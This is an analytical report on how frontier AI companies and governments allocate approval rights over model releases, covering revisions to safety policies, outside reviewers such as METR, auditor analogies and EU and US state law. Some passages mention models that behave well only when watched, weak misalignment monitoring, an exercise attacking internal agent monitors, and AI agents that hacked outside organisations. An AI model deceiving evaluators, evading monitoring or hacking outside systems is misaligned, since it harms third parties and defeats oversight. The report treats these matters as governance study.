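On 18 August 2026, Axios and Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI described the change more mildly, saying it would "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as deployment. The company does not appear to have published a new version by mid-October, and it is unclear whether it has since.

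In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". On 1 September 2026, it placed Astra at the Critical level without having publicly updated the framework first, and the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had stated only an expectation, but the framework lacked a rule that the company now needed.

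The missing rule was the standard for safeguards at the Critical level, a gap that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in 2025. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not define them. OpenAI described the safeguards it had chosen for Astra in its announcement and, two days later, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They included encrypting saved copies of the model, monitoring all work in which it used tools, and requiring it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

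These are serious protections, and OpenAI may have tailored them to Astra better than it could have a year earlier. But the public learned what OpenAI required of a Critical model at about the same time as it learned that Astra had met the requirement, so nobody outside the company could compare the model with a standard fixed in advance. Because OpenAI left the requirement unspecified until it needed one, it had much of the freedom that amending the policy would have given it.

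OpenAI also tightened its rules without waiting for the rewrite. Under the monitoring system it announced in August, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams. If these teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The 2025 framework gives staff no such power. Leadership could create it quickly, and could withdraw it as quickly, because no outside party has to agree.

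### Where the changes moved authority

In the table, loosening a limit on the company counts as a shift of power towards management, because executives can then do something the policy used to forbid or that would have required an amendment.

| Date and version | Change | Authority moved |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024, RSP 2.0 | The board no longer approves tests in advance; full testing every six months instead of three | Towards management |
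| 31 March 2025, RSP 2.1 | Anthropic need not define tests for the next safety level in advance | Towards management |
| 15 April 2025, Preparedness Framework 2 | Persuasion leaves the framework; OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival's are weaker | Towards management |
| 14 May 2025, RSP 2.2 | The ASL-3 security standard excludes more insiders | Towards management |
| 24 February 2026, RSP 3.0 | The implied commitment to pause disappears | Towards management |
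| 24 February 2026, RSP 3.0 | The board and the trust must approve reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Towards the board and trust |
| 2 April 2026, RSP 3.1 | Anthropic states that it may pause at any time, which was already true | Neither |
| 29 April 2026, RSP 3.2 | The trust may request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | Towards the trust |
| 26 May 2026, RSP 3.3 | Anthropic revises a weapons threshold and the rules for updates between reports | Neither |
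| 8 July 2026, RSP 3.4 | Fewer staff are entitled to unredacted reports | Towards management |
| 8 July 2026, RSP 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public report | Neither |

More of the changes favour management, but what each side gained matters more than the number of changes. The trust and the board mostly gained rights over how Anthropic reports and reviews its risks, while management mostly gained freedom to decide what the company must do before it trains or releases a model.

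### Should companies be free to revise their commitments?

A company that could never revise its policy would have to keep following its early mistakes. Anthropic's first rules made its staff rush their tests, and OpenAI's first method for judging safeguards could make a dangerous model look safe. A company can also stop intending to keep a commitment. Williams and Freund think it was better for Anthropic to drop its pause commitment openly and publish more about the risks. The alternatives they consider are pausing and falling behind, or keeping the commitment and relying on the exception, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk.

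Critics can reply that a safety commitment is only useful when it is hard to keep. If a company can revise it then, the commitment constrains the company only when it would have behaved well anyway. Williams and Freund partly agree. They accept that the old wording made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They doubt that a report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk but defends the release would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

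Anthropic's account gives support to both defenders and critics of its decision to drop the commitment. The company feared having to pause while less careful developers raced ahead, but wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". The commitment therefore wasn't blocking a particular release when Anthropic dropped it, which makes the decision look more principled. It also means that Anthropic acted based on a forecast, before anyone could see whether it would have kept the commitment.

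The argument from honesty is a good reason to let companies correct their rules in public, but a much weaker reason to let a looser rule apply immediately to a model that is almost ready for release. Anthropic recognises this problem in its roadmap, where it promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. The RSP has no similar promise about its own requirements.

A company could let stricter rules take effect immediately but delay looser ones by 90 days, unless an independent body such as the trust agreed to waive the delay. Under that rule, version 2.2 would have taken effect on 12 August 2025 without a waiver. Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against sophisticated insiders, postpone its release, or persuade the trustees that the old requirement was pointless. Anthropic's reasoning seems sound, and if it was, the trustees should have agreed quickly.

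The main objection is that companies may write weaker rules if loosening them later is harder. A permanent ban on loosening would probably have that effect, but a 90-day delay should have a much smaller one, because a company would be stuck with a bad rule for three months at most.

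## What outside reviewers and auditors can stop

In autumn 2026, no private reviewer outside Anthropic or OpenAI had the right to block a model's release. Outsiders had tested the models, read confidential risk reports and publicly called one inadequate, but the companies could still go ahead each time. Outsiders without a veto can still inform the people who have one, but only if they see enough evidence and report their findings before the decision.

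### Testing, reviewing, auditing and certifying

People often use "audit" for any outside scrutiny of an AI company, but the word covers four different jobs.

| Job | Question | Who did it in 2026 | What a bad result does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | METR and other evaluators | The company weighs it alongside its own tests |
| Reviewing an argument | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion about risk? | METR, for several of Anthropic's reports | The company faces criticism, in public if the reviewer may publish |
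| Auditing procedure | Did the company follow its own rules? | A third party that Anthropic promises to hire about once a year | The company learns that it broke a rule |
| Certifying | May the company go ahead? | No private body | The release waits |

When an outside tester runs out of hard tasks, it has to rely more on the company and can be left with too little evidence to justify a refusal. In June 2026, before Claude Mythos 5 was deployed, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on its abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend across earlier models and partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

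Certification is the only one of the four jobs that carries an approval right. Anthropic supports something close to it for the whole industry. It writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. It has not given any third party that power over its own models. The auditors that companies promised in the White House accord of September 2026 could do any of the other three jobs without being able to stop a release.

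### How Anthropic's external review works

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, sets out a full procedure for reviewing Risk Reports. Anthropic has to use it when a report is significantly redacted and covers a highly capable model, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The company hopes to make public reviews a regular practice but calls the procedure an experiment, because no well-established organisations do this work.

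Reviewers must know how to test for dangerous capabilities and how such tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being trained or watched. They must also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic says it should not choose a team whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at the company.

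The trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Without such a check, a company could look for a lenient reviewer. Suppose three qualified organisations each have a 70% chance of objecting to a doubtful report, independently of the others. If someone else picks one of them, the report has a 30% chance of passing. If the company can privately consult all three and hire whichever seems most lenient, the chance that at least one would pass the report is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The trust can prevent some of this, but the trustees may not know which organisations the company considered and rejected.

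The reviewers see much more than the public. Anthropic may withhold material from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and it expects to do so rarely. Different reviewers may cover different parts of the report, as long as at least one sees each part. This lets a biologist assess the section on biological weapons, but it may mean that nobody outside the company reads the whole argument.

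Reviewers then assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They also judge the redactions, including whether any of the hidden material is relevant to their disagreements. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

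The timing weakens the procedure considerably. The board and the trust normally get the report after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic sends it to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. If the executives approved a report and sent it to the board on 1 March, the reviewers might receive it on 8 March and publish their comments on 7 April. By then, a model whose release depended on the report could have been on sale for five weeks.

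Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finish before the board and trust consider the report, and may later require this. That would help the directors and trustees, but the executives could still have decided before the review began. The policy does not require Anthropic to answer the reviewers, follow their recommendations or delay anything because of their findings.

Aghion and Tirole's model shows why an earlier review could matter even without a veto. In the example where the board learns the facts on its own 10% of the time, management's preference determines 81% of decisions. If an outside review raised the board's chance of knowing the facts to 50%, management's share would fall to 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. A review that arrives after the decision leaves management's share at 81%, however good the review is.

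### The yearly check on procedure

Anthropic promises to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. The company states that this review will concern "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Such an auditor could check whether Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time, gave the full versions to at least 200 employees, and obtained the trust's approval for its reviewers. It could also check whether the Responsible Scaling Officer approved particular deployments, which would help clarify how Anthropic interprets "relevant" in that officer's duties. But a company could pass all these checks and still release a dangerous model after a bad risk assessment, because the auditor could confirm that executives approved the assessment without checking whether they were right.

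The auditor also has less protection than the reviewers of Risk Reports. Anthropic sets rules on independence and promises to seek the trust's approval in the section on external review, but it does not repeat these commitments in the clause on the yearly check, or promise there to publish the findings. The policy requires that the board be told about substantiated staff complaints that involve a material safety risk, but not about breaches the auditor finds.

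Procedure and outcomes can be hard to separate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company had introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but it did not run them on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had documented its filters would have missed this, but sampling conversations to see whether the filters were running might have revealed it months earlier. Such sampling seems a fair test of whether a company follows its own rules.

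### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to

OpenAI makes a weaker commitment to outside review. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group "may" seek independent expert opinion on the evidence before it, but doesn't have to. Any opinion it gets becomes part of the evidence for a recommendation that leadership can reject. OpenAI also plans to use outside testers when it judges that a deployment warrants it and that suitable testing is available.

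An expert who is consulted early can influence the recommendation before a release. Anthropic's reviewers have firmer rights but may come in too late to do so. A company could combine the two by requiring an outside opinion before the executives decide.

OpenAI has used outsiders for more than advice on releases. METR lists a brief independent investigation of how AI agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in, and an exercise in which METR attacked OpenAI's systems for monitoring its internal agents. An investigation after an accident can't block the release or training run that caused it, but it can inform the next approval.

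Google DeepMind has also worked with outside evaluators. METR names it, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, as a partner in pilot risk assessments. But the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework give the approval right to an internal corporate governance body, not to outside evaluators. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, that body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

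### METR's review of October 2026

In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, although they changed some wording and improved part of their methodology after feedback from the company. Anthropic's procedure for a full external review would not have allowed it such a veto, so METR worked under weaker terms than the policy sets when review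 is mandatory.

The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to how it had trained the models to behave. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because the models' abilities keep growing, so the argument that a model is too weak to do much harm has to be checked again for each stronger one. Good safeguards, by contrast, might also contain a model's successor.

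Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of its case. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. A low estimate from such methods is weak evidence of low risk, since the company might have reached the same estimate if the risk had been high.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Outside review was especially useful here because no reader of the public report could have found the problem.

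The review appeared 67 days after the report and seven weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. If the reviewers had found the risk unacceptable, they could have embarrassed Anthropic and perhaps persuaded its directors to act, but they could not have prevented those releases.

Anthropic changed the terms for outside evaluators before the review came out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, it announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR sent six people, who could publish their conclusions without risking a veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they received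 company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

The first results under this closer access came on 5 November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models in the August report posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A disagreement like this has no automatic effect, because only Anthropic's own conclusion counts under the policy.

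On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

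Closer access therefore gave METR more information but made its work harder for others to check. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion. Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on METR's judgement and independence.

It is harder to show that any of this changed a decision about a model. Anthropic announced its six-week delay less than six weeks after the critical review, but it had many reasons to improve its security and could have made the same choice without METR.

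### What earlier reviews changed

METR's earlier reviews changed what Anthropic wrote. The first covered a 2025 pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further confidential evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions.

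In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. One assessed the 11 February version and the other a revised version that METR received on 3 March, so readers can see how METR's assessment changed. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version, and promised another review if any further changes affected its opinions.

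In a third case, the review was less favorable to Anthropic. The company argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) responded on 8 May, again with an original and an updated review. The updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still says: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

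METR's criticism doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, because a weak argument can still have a true conclusion. But if Anthropic had been required to make a good case before releasing the model, it would have had more work to do first. It only had to publish a case, so it could improve the argument while people used the model.

### Accountants who can stop a share sale

The strongest argument for giving an outside auditor a veto is that it would improve the auditor's access to evidence. In October, METR had to judge Anthropic's monitoring from a report Anthropic had written. If the release had needed METR's approval, the reviewers could have withheld it until they had seen the monitoring records or run their own tests. A company in a hurry to release a model would then have had a good reason to give them what they asked for. A veto would also give part of the decision to someone who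 doesn't profit from the release.

American securities law already gives such a power to private auditors paid by the companies they audit. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Independent accountants must audit the financial statements in it. They check a sample of transactions, confirm balances with outsiders such as banks, and ask management to explain discrepancies.

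The accountants can then find that the statements present the company's finances fairly, object to particular items, declare the statements as a whole unreliable, or decline to give an opinion because they lack evidence. The SEC generally does not accept the last two. The company must also file the accountants' written consent to the use of their report. Without an acceptable opinion and that consent, the company can't lawfully go ahead with the sale. Anthropic's accountants could block its public offering in November 2026 in this way, but its safety reviewers had no comparable power over its models.

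The accountants can't block the sale just because they think the shares are a terrible investment. If the accounts are right, they have to give a clean opinion. An AI auditor could have a similarly limited veto. It would certify that a company's risk report was accurate, complete enough and supported by the evidence, and the company would decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking. METR's findings in October and May suggest that even this test could have held up a release.

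Auditors also need protection from the companies they audit. A listed American company can dismiss its auditor, but must announce the dismissal within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. These rules were not always enough. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen a strong reason not to upset its client. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

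Accenture's work for Anthropic raises a similar question. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Claude, so Accenture can earn money from the success of a model whose developer it evaluates. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on one partner, but Arthur Andersen also had many clients, so a firm's size may not be enough to keep it independent.

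### Objections to a veto

Very few organisations could do this work. Williams and Freund accept that this may limit what Anthropic can do now, but argue that the company could help by committing to work with new review bodies, which would show them there is demand. A veto would create even more demand, but any shortage of reviewers would then delay releases. METR finished its second review of the August report on 5 November. If Fable 5.1 had needed both reviews first, Anthropic would have released it about nine weeks later. Reviewers would probably work faster if a launch depended on them, but they might also feel pressure to be less thorough.

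An outside evaluator may also hesitate to offend AI companies if it relies on them for access or money. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies meter model use. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

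Gyges notes that accountants who had lived with or dated the people they audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's policy bars its formal reviewers from such relationships, but it seems to cover only current ones. It also permits close friendships and shared offices, which could make a reviewer reluctant to call a colleague's work dangerous.

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators have similar access but less power. A bank can't send its supervisors away for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, and the agencies behind them can order it to stop unsafe practices. Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, and METR's freedom to publish addresses part of the criticism. Anthropic can't retract a finding METR has published,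 and expelling the evaluators after a bad one would look terrible. This protects METR's ability to criticise but doesn't let it stop a release.

An auditor's veto could also make it less clear who is responsible, as a second approver inside the company can. Securities law deals with this by holding both the company and its auditor responsible. Investors can sue the auditor over serious errors in the statements it certified, unless the auditor can show that it investigated reasonably. They can also sue the company without proving that it was careless. Shared liability would work less well for a catastrophe that caused more damage than either could pay for.

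The lack of an agreed standard may be the hardest objection to answer. Accountants apply detailed rules that somebody else wrote, so a company can usually tell in advance what they will accept. AI companies and evaluators have no comparable rules for deciding when the evidence about a model is good enough. Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good risk assessment. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Until such tests exist, an auditor with a veto would be writing the standard while applying it, and companies would have some reason to call its refusals arbitrary.

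A company could start with a smaller change that needs no agreed standard. It could refuse to release a significantly more capable model until an outside reviewer had read the full risk report and the executives had answered the review in writing. The reviewer's objections could not block the release, and a deadline would keep the reviewer from blocking it by not responding. But the directors would see the objections while the release was still easy to stop, and the executives could not later claim that nobody had warned them.

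## What European, state and Chinese rules require

Governments can give an official the legal power to stop a release, which no private reviewer of Anthropic or OpenAI can do. But as of December 2026, only China required companies to get an official's agreement before offering a model to the public. The European Commission can act against a model that is already on the market. The American states with frontier AI laws mostly require companies to publish safety rules and follow them.

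| Rules | Must an outsider approve a release? | Must somebody inside the company approve it? | Who can order a model withdrawn under these rules? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; Commission's powers over general-purpose models in force since 2 August 2026 | No | Under the code of practice, the company must find the risk acceptable, but it chooses who decides | The European Commission, through a request backed by fines | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
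| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | No | The company chooses | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | The company chooses | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | The company chooses | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023 | In practice, yes | The company must complete a security assessment | The internet regulator and other agencies | Suspension of the service |

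### Who accepts the risk in Europe

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, but they don't need its permission to continue.

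Before an advanced model goes on the EU market, its developer evaluates it and decides whether the result is good enough. Official statements can make this sound like a government test. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, the Commission's technology chief said that such models "must be evaluated" before they go on the market.

The EU's voluntary code of practice spells out how a developer can meet these duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign. The Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

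The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the most important clause for approval rights. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the protections and assess the risks again. This covers more decisions than a veto on releases would, because the company must also determine that the risks are acceptable before it continues development.

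Under the code, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must define measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than it thought. It must also justify these choices. The code sets no maximum probability of harm, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about identical models and both comply.

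The code also lets each company choose who makes the finding. A signatory must assign responsibility for four jobs, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code describes one arrangement that is presumed to be adequate. In it, a board committee or an independent body oversees the process, and the executives who run research and product development own the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how those risks are managed and must not also run research or products. Internal or external auditors check that the process works.

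None of these four parties has an express right to refuse a release. But the monitoring rule separates the person who checks the risks from the people who create them, which Anthropic's policy doesn't do. If Anthropic's chief science officer still served as its Responsible Scaling Officer, the company would need someone else in the monitoring role to benefit from the presumption.

Before selling a model, a signatory must write a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The report must also describe how the company decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The company must give the Commission's AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The company does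 not need the AI Office's agreement to go ahead, and the office may first read about a model when customers are already using it.

### What the Commission can do about a model

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can demand documents and information, and *Article 92* (European Commission) lets it have independent experts evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary. Its strongest power, under *Article 93* (European Commission), is to "request" that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

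"Request" usually means that the other party can say no. Here, European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply, so the request works much more like an order. (Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover, for withholding information, but the article sets the same 3% maximum for every breach it lists.)

This is a reversal right, and it could be slow to use against a company that resisted. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Neither article lets the Commission take the model offline itself. A hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined at most $600 million. If it would lose $1 billion by withdrawing a model from Europe during the dispute,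 it might save money by refusing. But it would be defying a regulator whose goodwill it needs for every later model, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

If a company under investigation offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that commitment legally binding and close the case. A company could, for example, offer to deploy a certain kind of agent only after an independent expert had confirmed that its monitoring worked. If the Commission made that offer binding, the company could not remove the requirement for the expert's approval by amending its own policy.

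So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On 11 September, a spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

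The AI Office may not have enough people to use its powers often. Shortly before those powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. The office has formal authority over the most powerful models sold in Europe, but it depends heavily on the developers for information. It describes technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Talks are a sensible way to learn about a new technology, but a company that knows the regulator prefers them has less reason to fear a recall.

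It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers accidents before a release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. It also cited lawyers who think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority.

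The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If it applies here, the code's commitment to stop development when the risks are unacceptable may be impossible to enforce when it matters most. The Commission could argue that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside another company's systems is clearly operating in those conditions. The developers could reply that they never intended the agent to leave the test environment.

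The Act's rules on "human oversight" concern decisions about using an AI system, not about releasing one. Article 14 requires that people using high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire, be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. A recruiter can therefore reject the software's ranking, but has no say over whether the developer releases its next model.

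### How state laws turn promises into duties

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must cover how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and their "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

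The act doesn't prescribe those practices. A company could leave every release to its chief executive or require ten people to agree, as long as it describes the arrangement and follows it. New York and Illinois chose almost the same approach. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that all three laws require developers to "implement, comply with, and publish" their frameworks.

The duty to comply gives a company's promise legal force. Suppose a company writes that its head of safety must approve each release, and the chief executive releases a model without asking. This may damage the company's reputation if the rule is only in a voluntary policy, but if the rule is in the framework published under SB 53, the company has broken state law and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

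The act makes the company owe the state a duty to respect the head of safety's approval right, but does not let the head of safety sue to enforce it. The duty also depends on how the company words its policy. If the policy requires only a "review", the chief executive can overrule it without breaking the law.

The company can also change the wording of its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. If an executive deleted an approval rule just before a release, the company might not have to tell the public for almost a month.

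The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Penalties could add up over several violations, but the bad publicity from a state lawsuit would probably still cost the developer more.

SB 53 may help the head of safety more through its whistleblower protection. If an employee who manages the most serious risks has good reason to believe the developer has violated the act and reports this to the attorney general, the developer may not retaliate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could use this protection after the CEO ignored a refusal if the approval rule were in the company's legal framework. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate, but it can amend that promise, unlike the statute.

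The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general enforces the act, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees developers' disclosures.

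The dropped ban would not have given anyone an approval right. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court. But a developer's duty to follow its own framework can't replace the ban, which would have applied however weak that framework was. The best argument against the ban is that "unreasonable" gives a company little guidance about a model unlike any before it. Courts do apply similar standards to other new products, but usually after somebody has been hurt, when there is more evidence about the risk.

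Illinois instead requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins. The auditor won't be able to stop a release, but could discover that a company skipped an approval its framework required. Congress could still override all three laws, and OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would do so (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

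### How OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their legal frameworks

These laws make it important to know which of a company's documents is the legal one. When OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, it described the older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), although the new framework covers more in some ways.

One difference between the two frameworks is the size of the harm they cover. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework sets the level at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could help someone poison 200 people might therefore fall under only the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

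The legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Manipulation is one of four risks that signatories of the EU code must always assess, and the code requires measurable levels for each risk. OpenAI sets out three levels each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor models after release. This seems to fall short of the code, but OpenAI presents the document as a public summary of its EU framework, so the full version that the AI Office can read may contain more.

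OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's act. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the EU and is responsible for following the code there. The Irish company's board exercises "systemic risk oversight under this Framework for EU purposes".

This could give the Irish directors a real say, because their company supplies the model in Europe and could in principle decline to do so. But the framework gives them "oversight" without stating that a European release needs their approval. The parent company can normally replace them, and most of their information about a model must come from the people who built it. Even a successful refusal would stop the model only in Europe, while development and sales continued elsewhere.

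Their role in changing the framework is just as vague. OpenAI will present material updates to them and to the Safety and Security Committee, but could do so after the changes take effect. It will publish the updates within 30 days, the limit California sets.

The framework's reference to the Preparedness Framework could also cause a dispute. If OpenAI released a model without following that document's approval steps, California's attorney general could argue that the reference makes those steps part of the legal framework. OpenAI could answer that it only told readers where to learn more.

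Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described the company as the first major AI developer to detail its plans for complying with California's SB 53. Anthropic had endorsed the law, partly because it gives developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures.

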